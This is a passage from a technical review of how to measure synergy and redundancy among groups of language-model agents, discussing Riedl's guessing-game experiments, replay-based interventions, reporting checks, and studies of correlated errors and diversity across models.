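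Language-model agents change over time. In conversations between models, *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) found that the entropy of the words fell steadily from turn to turn. On MoltBook, *MoltNet* found that agents drifted further from their stated personas as they interacted more. An analyst who pools a long log into one table of counts assumes that no such change occurs. Where the system allows it, a safer method is to run the same task many times and compare the same round across runs, because each run provides an independent observation of that round.

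### High-order behaviour and high-order mechanism

Even a correct estimate of synergy describes only the statistics of the agents' behaviour. Riedl and Rosas distinguish this high-order behaviour from a high-order mechanism, a process that combines several inputs in a way that cannot be reduced to separate effects.

Simply adding agents' contributions together can produce synergy. Suppose two agents independently contribute 0 or 1 at random, and the target is their total. Each contribution alone gives 0.5 bits of information about the total and both together give 1.5, so there are at least 0.5 bits of synergy. Riedl's guessing game also uses a total of the agents' contributions, so synergy about the group's error does not by itself show that the agents adapt to one another.

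A high-order mechanism can also leave no synergy in the log. Suppose agent 3 outputs the XOR of the other two agents' bits, and agent 1 outputs 0 in every round. Agent 3's output then always equals agent 2's, as if agent 3 were copying it. The dependence on agent 1 would show up in the log only if agent 1 sometimes output 1.

Interventions distinguish these mechanisms. In the additive case, changing agent 1's bit from 0 to 1 always raises the total by 1. With XOR, the same change raises agent 3's output if agent 2's bit is 0 and lowers it if that bit is 1. A high-order mechanism is present if the effect of changing one agent depends on what the other agent does. Riedl and Rosas also suggest fitting models that allow interactions among more and more parts and checking whether the added interactions improve the fit.

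### Replaying agents from the same context

An engineer can restore the text a language-model agent had read and sample its response as often as the budget allows, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain because they cannot return it to an exact earlier state.

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, used this approach to study how posts spread. An agent saw a political post and how many of the accounts it followed had shared it, then decided whether to share it. They varied the post, the number of accounts followed and the number of those that had shared the post separately, and queried the model 200 times for each combination. Simulations based on these measurements closely predicted how far posts spread in networks of 1,000 real language-model agents, including how many initial sharers were needed to reach at least half of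 the network.

Coding only the fraction of contacts that had shared a post would merge two situations in which the study's agents behaved differently. An agent with 2 sharers among 10 contacts shared the post with a probability of at most 0.01. With 20 sharers among 100 contacts, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post.

Replays can replace much of the estimation from counts. If two agents act at the same time and the software draws their responses separately, their outputs are independent once their contexts, c1 and c2, are fixed:

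p(x1′,x2′|c1,c2) = p(x1′|c1) p(x2′|c2)

The analyst can then measure each agent's output probabilities separately and multiply them. Suppose each agent outputs one bit and sees only the pair's previous two bits. Replaying each agent 200 times in each of the four possible contexts takes 1,600 queries, and each measured probability has a standard error of at most 0.035. Agents with long histories almost never see the same context twice, so the analyst would have to replay a sample of contexts from the log.

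Engineers can also use replays to test whether agents are coupled, by changing one message from agent 2, keeping the rest of agent 1's context the same, and comparing agent 1's responses over many replays. For the persistent pair, the change has no effect on those responses because neither agent reads the other's output. The test therefore correctly classifies a case that several null models misclassify. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) measures influence between copies by deleting a message from another copy or by blocking the receiver's access to it inside the network.

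When the agents are copies, it matters what a message is replaced with. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) studies agents that send each other internal states instead of text. It compares the real message with no message, a message the sender wrote about a different problem, and a message the receiver generated itself. If the message about a different problem works as well as the real one, the receiver is not using the real message's content. The comparison with the receiver's own message directly tests whether a second copy is superfluous, because if that message works as well as the real one, the sender adds nothing the receiver could not have produced alone. The paper also cautions that a message can contain information the receiver never uses.

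An engineer can also keep the context fixed and swap the weights. Suppose agents 1 and 2 are copies of the same model and agree on most decisions. If a different model, given agent 2's exact context, agrees with agent 1 equally often, the shared context is enough to explain the agreement. If it agrees less often, that suggests the shared weights contributed, although the new model may simply be less reliable at the task.

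The most informative null model may be a new run of the same agents without the coupling. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) uses identical agents that send no messages, and varies only which of the others' past actions each agent can observe. If no agent can observe the others, they all still have the same weights, instructions and shared inputs, but any synergy that remains cannot come from observing one another. The comparison still needs many runs because agents vary from one run to the next. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compared two ways of sharing information between agents with a baseline without coordination, on retail customer-service tasks. It found no detectable effect, but it had only 8 to 17 informative pairs of runs in the cases where coordination could have helped.

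In addition to an ordinary log, all these experiments require the exact model version, the sampling settings, the full context and the state of any files or tools the agent used. A company may have withdrawn the model since the log was made. An altered message can also create a situation that would never occur in practice, so the result applies only to the alterations tested. Replaying only the next response captures the immediate effect, so measuring later effects requires running the whole group again from the altered message onward.

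### The reporting checks of Riedl and Rosas

Riedl and Rosas list 14 points that a report of synergy should cover. They intend these as questions that researchers should be able to answer about their claims, and they accept exceptions if the researcher gives a reason.

| Check | What the researcher should report |
|---|---|
| 1. Quantity and sign | The exact formula, and which sign means synergy |
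| 2. Order | The number of parts, the size of the subsets analysed, and the rule for combining results |
| 3. Reading | Whether the evidence is observational or interventional, whether the claim concerns behaviour or mechanism, and the highest rung of evidence reached |
| 4. Scope | The systems and tasks covered, and what the claim does not show |
| 5. Parts | The unit of analysis, the reason for it, and one alternative |
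| 6. Target | The target, how the researcher obtained it, and one alternative |
| 7. Timescale | The time lag, and how the result changes with other lags |
| 8. Redundancy function | The function, the reason for it, and results from a second function of a different kind |
| 9. Estimator and sample | The coding method, the sample size compared with the number of possible states, the effective sample size, and the bias correction |
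| 10. Null model | What it keeps and what it destroys |
| 11. Strength | The total information, next to any net balance or emergence score |
| 12. Whole minus sum | The limits of the practical criterion |
| 13. Ground truth | Whether the analysis gives the right answers for COPY, XOR, AND and UNQ |
| 14. Provenance | Software versions, code, random seeds, and the number of repeats and samples |

The eleventh check helps avoid mistaking a weak effect for a strong one. It also shows whether O-information is near zero because there is little information or because redundancy and synergy cancel out. Riedl and Rosas advise dividing synergy by the target's entropy or by the total information when comparing groups, because a prompt that merely makes agents more varied can raise the number of bits.

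The twelfth check includes a warning that, if the individual agents carry almost no information about the macro signal's future, a positive score may show only that the signal is predictable, as with the parity of the ten strangers' coins.

For the thirteenth check, the researcher runs the analysis on four small systems with known answers. One of them, UNQ, is the divided pair, which is included because MMI and BROJA disagree about it. The four systems test the formulas and the code, but they have no time steps, so an analysis can pass all four and still find false synergy in agents that take turns, drift or have good memories. Simulated logs of such agents, with the same number of rounds as the real data, would also test for these errors.

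## Experiments with groups of agents that run one model

Riedl's study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, is probably the most direct attempt so far to measure synergy among copies of a language model. Ten agents play a guessing game in which each chooses a number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents exchange no messages, never see one another's guesses and do not know how many others are playing. They are still coupled, because all ten receive the same hint, "too high" or "too low", which depends on the total of their guesses.

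### Why identical guesses miss the target

In an example from Riedl's summary of the study, the target is 55. The total is 50 if all ten agents guess 5 and 60 if they all guess 6. Ten identical whole numbers always add up to a multiple of ten, so the agents can't reach 55 if they all guess the same number. They could reach it if five of them guessed 5 and the other five guessed 6.

Identical agents that use binary search, always guessing the midpoint of the remaining range, reach this impasse within five rounds. They start at 25, for a total of 250, and go down to 12 and then 5. The total is now 50, which is too low, so they try 8 and then 6. Every agent has now learned that 5 is too low and 6 is too high, so one that assumes the others will repeat their guesses has no numbers left to try.

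The agents can hit the target without any planning. If each one flips a coin between 5 and 6, the total is 55 whenever exactly five choose 6, which happens in about 25 per cent of rounds. Random sampling can therefore supply the differences the group needs, so a group that hits the target has not necessarily coordinated. Riedl's preliminary runs fit this explanation. They covered 7,150 groups of 3 to 15 agents and a range of temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50 per cent, while each additional agent reduced them by about 8 per cent.

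### Three prompts and their effects

For the main experiment, Riedl used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 1 and ran 200 groups of ten agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the prompt gave the rules of the game. The persona condition added a character for each agent from a library of 20, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The theory-of-mind condition, named after psychologists' term for reasoning about other minds, kept the personas and instructed agents to consider what others might guess and to complement them. One agent in this condition reasoned that if someone else picked 9 or 10, "my 8 will help cover the lower part safely".

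All three prompts included an instruction to begin with binary search. Some of the similarity between the agents therefore came from their instructions and would probably have appeared in groups of different models too.

The three conditions did not differ significantly in success rate, but they did in the measures of synergy. The table gives the share of groups whose emergence capacity was significantly above the null model. Emergence capacity is the synergistic information that two agents' present states provide about their joint next state. The table also gives p-values for whether the typical group in each condition exceeded the null model after Riedl removed a linear time trend.

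| Result | Plain | Personas | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant emergence capacity | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| The same, with MMI and the Miller–Madow correction | 22% | 26% | 12% |
| Emergence capacity with three symbols per agent, p-value | 0.0004 | < 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| Practical criterion, p-value | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Practical criterion with three symbols, p-value | < 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.009 |

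The theory-of-mind groups have the weakest evidence of synergy in every row. With two symbols per agent, their emergence capacity was only marginally above the null model (p = 0.099), and with three symbols there was no sign of emergence capacity. This is hard to reconcile with Riedl's summary that these groups have strong and sustained emergence capacity. In their favour, the practical criterion was significant only in the theory-of-mind condition when the analysis used just the first ten rounds (p = 0.028).

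The main argument for the theory-of-mind groups uses another measure, the information that three agents' current guesses carry about the group's next error. Riedl found more of this information in the theory-of-mind condition than in either of the other two (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). Riedl and Rosas report that a normalised version of the measure was indistinguishable from zero in the plain and persona conditions, and conclude that thinking about other agents moved the groups from chaos into a stable state.

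Riedl also calculated how much three agents reveal beyond the most informative pair among them. This extra information was significant in about 20 per cent of all groups, so some structure went beyond pairs. However, the theory-of-mind condition had less of it than the plain condition (p = 0.036) and about as much as the persona condition. The theory-of-mind groups were more predictable, but the additional information was available from two agents without the third. This would be expected if the instruction mostly made the agents more redundant, although the best pair may have some synergy of its own.

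Predictability is also an unreliable sign of cooperation. When groups were tested one at a time, about 2 per cent of those running GPT-4.1 had significant three-agent information, compared with 15.8 per cent of those running Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the Llama groups failed the task because they kept swinging between too high and too low. A group in such a loop is easy to predict, so a high score can result from repeated failure as well as from cooperation.

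### How 600 weak results become one strong one

By the practical criterion, 21 of the 600 GPT-4.1 groups (3.5 per cent) were significantly above the null model at the 5 per cent level, fewer than the roughly 30 expected by chance. But when Riedl pooled all the p-values, the combined result was significant (p < 10^−16).

Both results can be correct. Riedl used Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values and can detect a slight tendency towards low values across many groups. If all 600 groups had a p-value of 0.2, none would pass individually, but the pooled p-value would be below 10^−30. The pooled p-value depends heavily on the groups that do not pass. With Llama 3.1 8B, 3.3 per cent of groups passed individually, almost the same share as with GPT-4.1, but the pooled p-value was 1.

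A significant pooled result means that the null model fails to describe at least one group, but it does not show how many groups depart from the model or why. If the null model is slightly wrong in the same direction for every group, 600 small errors add up just as 600 small effects would. Fisher's method is also very sensitive to p-values near zero. A group that beats all 200 shuffled versions of its data should get a p-value of about 0.005. If the software recorded it as exactly zero, that one group would make the pooled result significant regardless of the other 599.

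The size of the effect is more informative than the pooled p-value. The median score on the practical criterion, after subtracting the null model's median, was 0.19 bits for the raw data. Removing each agent's linear time trend reduced it to 0.07 bits. When Riedl instead removed the behaviour of simulated agents that only do binary search, the median was 0.11 bits.

Even these positive scores do not strictly meet the criterion, which requires Ψ itself to be positive. A positive score after Riedl's correction means only that Ψ was higher in the real data than in the shuffled data. Some correction is necessary because small samples inflate each of the ten single-agent terms that Ψ subtracts. With 14 transitions, this makes Ψ about 0.46 bits too low for unrelated agents. But the shuffled data keep some of the real groups' redundancy, so their true Ψ may be below zero. A group could then have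 a positive corrected score while its Ψ is still negative.

### Memory as a rival explanation

The emergence-capacity results have a different problem, because uncoupled agents with good memories can also score above shuffled blocks of rounds. Each agent in the guessing game sees its own earlier guesses and usually starts from the last one, so a group could pass the test even if no member's guesses depend on another's.

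Riedl ran several robustness tests, but most of them leave this explanation standing:

- *A second redundancy function.* Riedl repeated the analysis with MMI and described it as conservative about synergy because it overestimates redundancy. But a function that finds more redundancy also finds more synergy, so BROJA would have been the strict choice.
- *Removing a time trend.* Binary search falls steeply from 25 to 12 to 5 and then levels off. Subtracting a straight line leaves much of this curve in the data of all ten agents.
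- *Shuffling identities.* More groups had significant three-agent synergy when Riedl compared them with shuffled blocks of rounds than when the comparison shuffled guesses among the agents within each round. Riedl infers that the synergy depends on lasting identities. Uncoupled agents with good memories would produce the same pattern, because swapping guesses within a round leaves the group's total unchanged, while shuffling rounds disrupts how the total develops.

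The simulated binary searchers are a better baseline, but they are deterministic and identical. GPT-4.1 agents make random choices and then remember them, so they can differ from the simulation without coordinating.

A stronger control would use GPT-4.1 agents that receive recorded hints from another group's game with the same target. These agents would have the same weights, prompts and kind of memory as the originals, but their guesses could not affect their teammates. Any synergy among them would have to come from memory or from the hints they have in common. If the real groups showed more synergy, the difference would be evidence that coupling matters.

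### Synergy, redundancy and success

Riedl next asked whether synergy helps groups to hit the target. Successful groups stop playing, which leaves failing groups more time to develop a pattern, so Riedl measured synergy and redundancy over the first ten rounds only. About 23 per cent of groups had already finished by then and had no score. To compensate, Riedl gave extra weight to groups that were still playing and had similarly difficult targets.

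Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but their interaction did (coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014). Synergy was more strongly associated with success in groups that also had more redundancy. A one-unit increase in redundancy, on the scale of the regression, multiplied the odds ratio for synergy by about 1.27. Riedl and Rosas conclude that groups need both a common goal and complementary roles, as human teams do.

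Memory could also produce this result. Under MMI, which Riedl used here, memory alone gives two uncoupled agents both redundancy and synergy. A group whose members hold their guesses steady would therefore have high values of both, and steady guesses make the total easier to correct. The regression does not distinguish this explanation from complementary roles.

The study gives weaker evidence that synergy causes success. Riedl estimated that the theory-of-mind prompt raised the success rate by 3.4 percentage points through its effect on synergy, with a confidence interval from about 0 to 7 points (p = 0.053). The experiment randomised the prompts but not the synergy, so this estimate assumes that nothing else influenced both synergy and success. A group's memory could plausibly have influenced both. Riedl acknowledges that the link to performance is hard to establish and lists other limitations: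 the study used a single task, entropy is difficult to estimate from short games, and the analysis relied on pairs of agents, which misses synergy among larger sets.

### Repeats with other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, running 100 groups per condition, though the percentages for the smallest model imply 200. Each table cell lists results for the plain, persona and theory-of-mind conditions, in that order. The p-values are for the typical group's score after correction for bias and time trend.

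| Model | Groups that hit the target (%) | Emergence capacity, p-values | Practical criterion, p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11, 14, 5.5 | 0.25, 0.02, 0.06 | 0.01, 0.23, 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53, 59, 61 | 0.11, 0.01, 0.20 | 0.002, 0.001, 0.006 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60, 75, 71 | 0.006, 0.19, 0.003 | 0.22, < 0.001, < 0.001 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51, 71, 58 | < 0.001 in all three | 0.05, 0.01, < 0.001 |

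Most models show some sign of synergy, but the prompts do not rank consistently. Personas alone seem to have helped Gemini and Qwen hit the target. Qwen's rate rose from 51 to 71 per cent, an increase that would be unlikely by chance (p is about 0.004 in a simple comparison of the two rates). Adding the theory-of-mind instruction did not improve on personas alone by more than 2 percentage points for any of the four models, and it coincided with a fall from 14 to 5.5 per cent for the smallest Llama.

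The two ways of testing the practical criterion can also give different results. For Gemini, the typical group was far above the null model in two conditions, but the pooled p-value was 0.66. For GPT-4.1, both tests were significant in all three conditions.

Qwen agents often got stuck in their own reasoning once they had learned, for example, that 8 was too low and 9 too high. Some recognised that the other players might be changing their guesses, but they kept rereading the instructions without settling on a number. Riedl calls this "paralysis under coordination ambiguity". Qwen's prompt therefore needed an extra line telling agents to repeat their last guess if they found themselves re-evaluating it more than once. Repeating a guess strengthens an agent's memory, which can falsely appear as synergy on the emergence-capacity test. Qwen's very low p-values on that test may be partly due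 to this instruction.

No independent team appears to have repeated the decomposition on these models or newer ones. Other researchers have studied the same game with different measures, and their results help explain what the agents were doing.

### The same game with human players

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared language models with people who had played the game in an earlier experiment. The study matched its groups of models to 18 human sessions, each with 2 to 17 players and ten games of up to 15 rounds. In half of the games the players learned only the direction of the error, and in the other half they also learned its size. The models were DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

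People improved from game to game, while most model groups did not. People also made much better use of precise feedback. In groups of two or three, they solved 98 per cent of the games in which they learned the size of the error, while the models solved 41 to 70 per cent when they answered without reasoning first. The gap disappeared when players learned only the direction of the error. People then solved 86 per cent of the games, and the models 68 to 93 per cent.

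Players who all respond in the same way can overshoot when they get precise feedback. If three agents learn that their total is 30 too low and each adds 30, the new total is 60 too high. Maini and colleagues measured how strongly groups reacted to an error, on a scale where −1 is an exact correction. Human groups averaged −0.77, so they corrected slightly too little, while model groups averaged −1.39 and overshot.

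The models also changed their guesses far more often than people did, and no language-model agent in the main comparison kept the same number throughout a game. The share of people who did so rose from 4 per cent in groups of two or three to 19 per cent in groups of ten or more. Each player who keeps the same number leaves one fewer person to coordinate.

Maini and colleagues also found that agents running the same model sometimes made identical guesses. A published reasoning trace from a two-player game shows how this can happen. A DeepSeek-V3.1 agent wrote that it had opened all nine previous games with 25, and chose 25 again. If both copies open with 25, their total of 50 must be wrong, because the target in these games was always between 51 and 100.

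Asking the agents to differ did not solve the problem. In one test, the prompt encouraged each agent to develop a consistent role unlike the others', and the agents learned the group's total after every round. Small groups took longer to find the target in five of the six comparisons. Giving the agents different temperatures made little difference either.

Changing the shared weights was more effective. Maini and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 14B to keep its previous guess more often. The original model changed its guess almost every round, and the fully trained version almost never did. Partly trained versions often solved the most games and needed the fewest rounds. The group swings back and forth if every copy always changes its guess, and it never corrects its error if no copy does. When each copy sometimes keeps its guess, only part of the group changes at once,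 so the copies play different roles despite having the same weights and disposition.

### Letting copies observe one another

In these games an agent learns about the others only through the group's total. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* varied the number of observation links among ten agents, where each link let one agent see another's past actions. The number ranged from 0 to 90, and with 90 links every agent could observe all the others. The agents ran Qwen2.5 7B with identical prompts and played six games of 20 rounds each.

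The logs show that observation coupled the agents. The study compared each agent's change of action with the previous actions of the agents it could see and of those it could not. In the number-guessing game, when the average guess of the visible agents was one point higher, the observer's next guess rose by an additional 0.49 points. For agents it could not see, the increase was 0.14 points. Visible agents also had a significant effect in the other five games.

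In most games the agents imitated those they could see. The apparent exception was a game in which agents choose whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only if fewer than 70 per cent of them attend. An agent was slightly less likely to move towards the bar if the agents it could see had just gone, which the study interprets as avoidance. However, the effect of agents it could not see was more than four times as strong, probably because every agent learned the total attendance. After accounting for this general reaction to attendance, the agents may have imitated those they could see in this game too.

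The effect of imitation depended on the game. In the number-guessing game, groups with more links came closer to the target. The published scores imply that the average error, with early rounds weighted more heavily, fell from about 67 with no links to 44 with every possible link, for targets between 0 and 500. In a public-goods game, where contributing tokens benefits the group but lowers the contributor's own payoff, agents copied one another's low contributions, and the group's total payoff fell from 9,299 with no links to 5,514 with every possible link.

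The pattern of links also affected results in some games. The experimenters compared four layouts of 40 links, including one with two tight clusters joined by a narrow bridge. In the public-goods game, a variant of that game, and the bar game, this layout gave the worst results, and groups did 13 to 33 per cent worse than with the best layout. It made no significant difference to number-guessing.

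The study did not separate redundant from synergistic information, but widespread imitation should make the agents' records more redundant. Its results therefore suggest that coupling copies of a model can increase redundancy, which can improve or harm the group's performance. Every run used the same small model, with 12 repeats of each setting, and other models might use their observations differently.

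Anthropic compared connected copies of newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, with the standard approach of running separate copies in parallel. It gave 45 agents the same prompt to look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new.

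A difference in the number of vulnerabilities found would not by itself be evidence of synergy. A forum can help agents avoid searching the same files, so each contributes more unique information. It can also let one agent combine its partial finding with another's to identify a flaw that neither could have found alone. To tell these benefits apart, an analyst would need to trace which posts led to each finding.

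### What the experiments show about shared weights

Riedl's study varied the prompts, but every group ran a single model, so the study cannot show how much the shared weights contributed to redundancy. Riedl and Rosas expect cloned parts to supply only redundancy without differentiation, and they cite the study's personas as a way to engineer it.

On that account, the plain groups should have had the least synergy, since their members had the same weights, prompt and hints. Yet significant emergence capacity was about twice as common in these groups as in the theory-of-mind groups. One possible reason is that random sampling already makes copies differ enough to produce synergy, which would undermine the claim that copies can only repeat each other. Another is that the test was measuring memory, which would undermine the test.

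Some evidence supports the first explanation. Riedl used a regression to check whether some agents consistently guessed higher than others or changed their guesses at different rates. In the plain condition, the agents differed significantly in 68 per cent of the Llama 3.1 70B groups, 64 per cent of the Gemini groups and 89 per cent of the Qwen groups. Only random choices, and each agent's memory of its own choices, could have made these copies diverge. But the regression does not account for memory from one round to the next, so an agent that happened to guess high early and stayed near that number could appear to have a lasting role.

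Personas increased the differences between agents in all four of the other models, but Riedl found no significant effect of any particular persona on success, synergy or redundancy. Groups with more varied personas did no better than groups with similar ones.

Maini and colleagues varied the weights by mixing Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek agents in the same group. The mixed groups behaved more diversely but were no more successful. When the feedback gave only the direction of the error, mixed groups of two or three solved 80 per cent of their games, within the range of the single-model groups. When it also gave the size of the error, they solved only 14 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the worst single model. Different weights were not enough to make the agents complement one another.

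The results from these mixed groups cannot show how shared weights affect synergy, because Maini and colleagues measured performance, not information. The models also differ in skill and in how strongly they react to errors, and either difference could affect a group's results. A direct test would apply Riedl's analysis to single-model and mixed groups with the same prompts, using models that perform about equally well alone. Some groups of each kind would also receive recorded hints, to measure how much memory contributes.

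## How much copies of one model repeat each other

No published study appears to have run that test, but several have measured overlap between language models in simpler ways. The results are easy to misread because overlap can mean similar wording, agreement on answers, or redundant information about a target.

Two code reviews can be worded almost identically but reach opposite verdicts, such as "safe to merge" and "not safe to merge", or reach the same verdict in quite different words. If two agents pass every file, they always agree, but their verdicts carry no information about which files have faults, and so no redundant information about the faults. If one agent instead always reports the opposite of the other's verdict, they never agree, but their verdicts are fully redundant because an observer can reverse one to get the other.

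### Two varied agents against sixteen identical ones

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of 2 to 16 agents on seven benchmarks, sets of questions with known answers, covering arithmetic, logic, medicine and common sense. The agents ran on three small open models: Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each group settled on the majority answer, either after agents answered separately (voting) or after they discussed the question for four rounds (debate).

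For each of the study's four levels of diversity, the table gives the number of agents needed to match 16 identical agents and the best average accuracy at any group size.

| Level | Models in a group | Personas | Agents needed (voting, debate) | Best accuracy (voting, debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | One | None | 16, 16 | 65.5%, 65.5% |
| L2 | One | Different | 8, 12 | 66.0%, 66.1% |
| L3 | Several | None | 4, 4 | 71.5%, 71.3% |
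| L4 | Several | Different | 2, 2 | 76.9%, 77.4% |

Sixteen identical agents averaged 65.3 per cent in voting and 65.5 per cent in debate, while two fully varied agents averaged 67.7 and 67.9 per cent.

The voting result for two agents is weak evidence that they combined different information, because a vote between two agents cannot correct an error. If they disagree, the vote is tied, and with random tie-breaking the pair's accuracy is the average of the two agents' own accuracies. The varied pair probably did better because its members were individually more accurate or more often gave answers that the software could read. In a further test, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini scored 0 to 6 per cent on the logic questions without personas and 35 to 55 per cent with them. Guessing among four options would score about 25 per cent, so many of the answers without personas were probably in the wrong format.

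The scores for identical agents are also averages over the three models. On the logic questions, two varied agents scored 38.9 per cent in debate, above the 36.8 per cent average for 16 identical agents but below the 44.4 per cent for 16 Mistral agents. The paper gives two voting averages, 67.7 and 72.5 per cent, for what appears to be the same varied pair.

The larger groups provide better evidence, since a majority can correct individual errors. The best accuracy was about 6 points higher with several models than with one, even without personas. Personas alone raised accuracy by less than a point.

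### Counting effective channels

Yang, Qu and colleagues explain the plateau by the number of effective channels, meaning independent sources of information about the answer. They estimate this number from the agents' texts, without an answer key:

1. Convert each agent's full reasoning into an embedding, and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of embeddings. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
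3. Arrange the similarities in an n × n table, where n is the number of agents, and divide every entry by n.
4. Compute the table's eigenvalues, λ1 to λn. They add up to 1 and describe how the texts are spread over independent directions.
5. Compute the entropy of the eigenvalues and raise 2 to that power:

**K\* = 2^H, where H = −Σ λj log2 λj**

For two texts with a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1. Their entropy is 0.47 bits, so K\* is 1.38. K\* would be 1 for identical texts and 2 for texts with a similarity of 0.

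On the science benchmark ARC, K\* in voting was 1.20 for identical agents, 1.35 with personas, 1.25 with several models and 1.52 with both. Personas raised K\* about three times as much as using several models did, but improved accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 2.5 points for several models. Copies of one model can therefore produce varied text without much more useful information. Yang, Qu and colleagues acknowledge that K\* measures differences in meaning whether or not they matter to the task.

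They also computed K\* using only the agents that answered correctly. Group size and type explained 6 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Adding K\* raised this to 21 per cent, and adding the version for correct agents instead raised it to 39 per cent. But that version can't exceed the number of correct agents, so some of its relationship with accuracy is automatic. It also measures how differently agents reason towards the same answer, so a high value doesn't mean they disagree on the answer.

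The average similarity between agents' texts fell from L1 to L4 and rose with the number of agents at every level. Shared weights alone cannot explain the rise, because when identical agents answer separately, the expected similarity of any two does not depend on how many others there are. In mixed groups, the rise could come from repeated models. When 16 agents are split as evenly as possible between three models, about 29 per cent of pairs share a model. Debate could also make agents more alike. *Tracing Coordination Dynamics in Multi-Turn LLM Discussions* found that agents' wording and meaning converged over the rounds of 7,500 simulated discussions.

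Different models can also write similar text. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. In 79 per cent of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

However, highly similar answers do not always repeat an idea. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found that 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs also exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so high similarity between different ideas does not explain the whole effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues sorted 750 metaphors from 15 newer models by idea, 80.5 per cent compared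 time to a river. Neither study measured redundancy about a correct answer, because these requests do not have one.

### What a further agent adds

The information that a second agent adds to the first is

**I(X2;Y|X1) = Un2 + Syn**

If this increment is small, the second agent has little unique information and the pair has little synergy, provided that neither part is negative.

Yang, Qu and colleagues measured gains in accuracy, which can differ from gains in information. In the earlier example of two copies reporting a test result, the second report adds 0.21 bits, but a vote between the two is no more accurate than either alone. Any group, not only one made of copies, will eventually plateau, because the gains in information cannot add up to more than the initial uncertainty about the answer.

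The paper also proves that agents answering in parallel together carry no more information about the answer than the sum of what each carries alone. For two agents, this limit is equivalent to saying that synergy cannot exceed redundancy. The proof assumes that the agents' outputs are independent once the question and the correct answer are known. As with a common input, this assumption already rules out net synergy, so the limit cannot be used to test for it. The two copies that each hold half of a secret key exceed the limit.

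The theory also holds the question fixed. But the exact text of a benchmark question determines its correct answer, so no uncertainty about the answer remains for the agents to remove. To avoid this, an analyst could fix only a general feature, such as the subject. The agents' outputs would then no longer be independent given the correct answer, because several agents fail together on harder questions.

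### Errors within one model and across models

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared copies of one model with different models by scoring each answer as right or wrong and correlating the errors across questions. Repeated answers from a single model had an error correlation of 0.80, while six different models of similar accuracy averaged 0.42. In votes among three answers, the mixed group was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate.

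These figures measure agreement on errors, but a simple model can convert them into information about a target. Suppose the correct answer is yes half the time and no half the time, and each agent is right 80 per cent of the time in either case. The first agent's answer then provides 0.28 bits of information about the correct answer.

| Second agent | Error correlation | Both wrong | Added information (bits) |
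|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat of the first | 1 | 20% | 0 |
| Copy | 0.80 | 17% | 0.02 |
| Different model | 0.42 | 11% | 0.08 |
| Agent with independent errors | 0 | 4% | 0.18 |

A second copy of a model adds just over a quarter as much information as a different model does. Each agent on its own has the same relation to the answer, so under Williams and Beer's function, MMI and BROJA, redundancy is 0.28 bits in every row and the added information is synergy. In this example, more overlap between the agents' errors reduces synergy and leaves redundancy unchanged.

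Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive the increment for yes-or-no questions when errors do not depend on the correct answer. With E1 and E2 recording whether each agent is wrong, it is

**I(X2;Y|X1) = I(X2;Y) − I(X1;X2) + I(E1;E2)**

The last term equals I(X1;X2|Y), which the parallel limit assumes to be zero. In the copy row it is 0.40 bits. If it were zero, the second copy would add −0.38 bits, which is impossible, so the assumption cannot hold for agents with such strongly correlated errors.

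Real copies do not repeat each other exactly. In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, Brenne and Meske (2026) gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight numerical estimation tasks. Pooling the three models reduced the error, and so did averaging repeated estimates from one model, which would have had no effect if those estimates had been identical.

Different models also make the same errors far more often than chance would predict. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Among 349 models on another, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when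 models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, fewer than the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right for 98.4 per cent of them.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. With k judges and an average error correlation of φ, the effective number of independent votes is

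**k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]**

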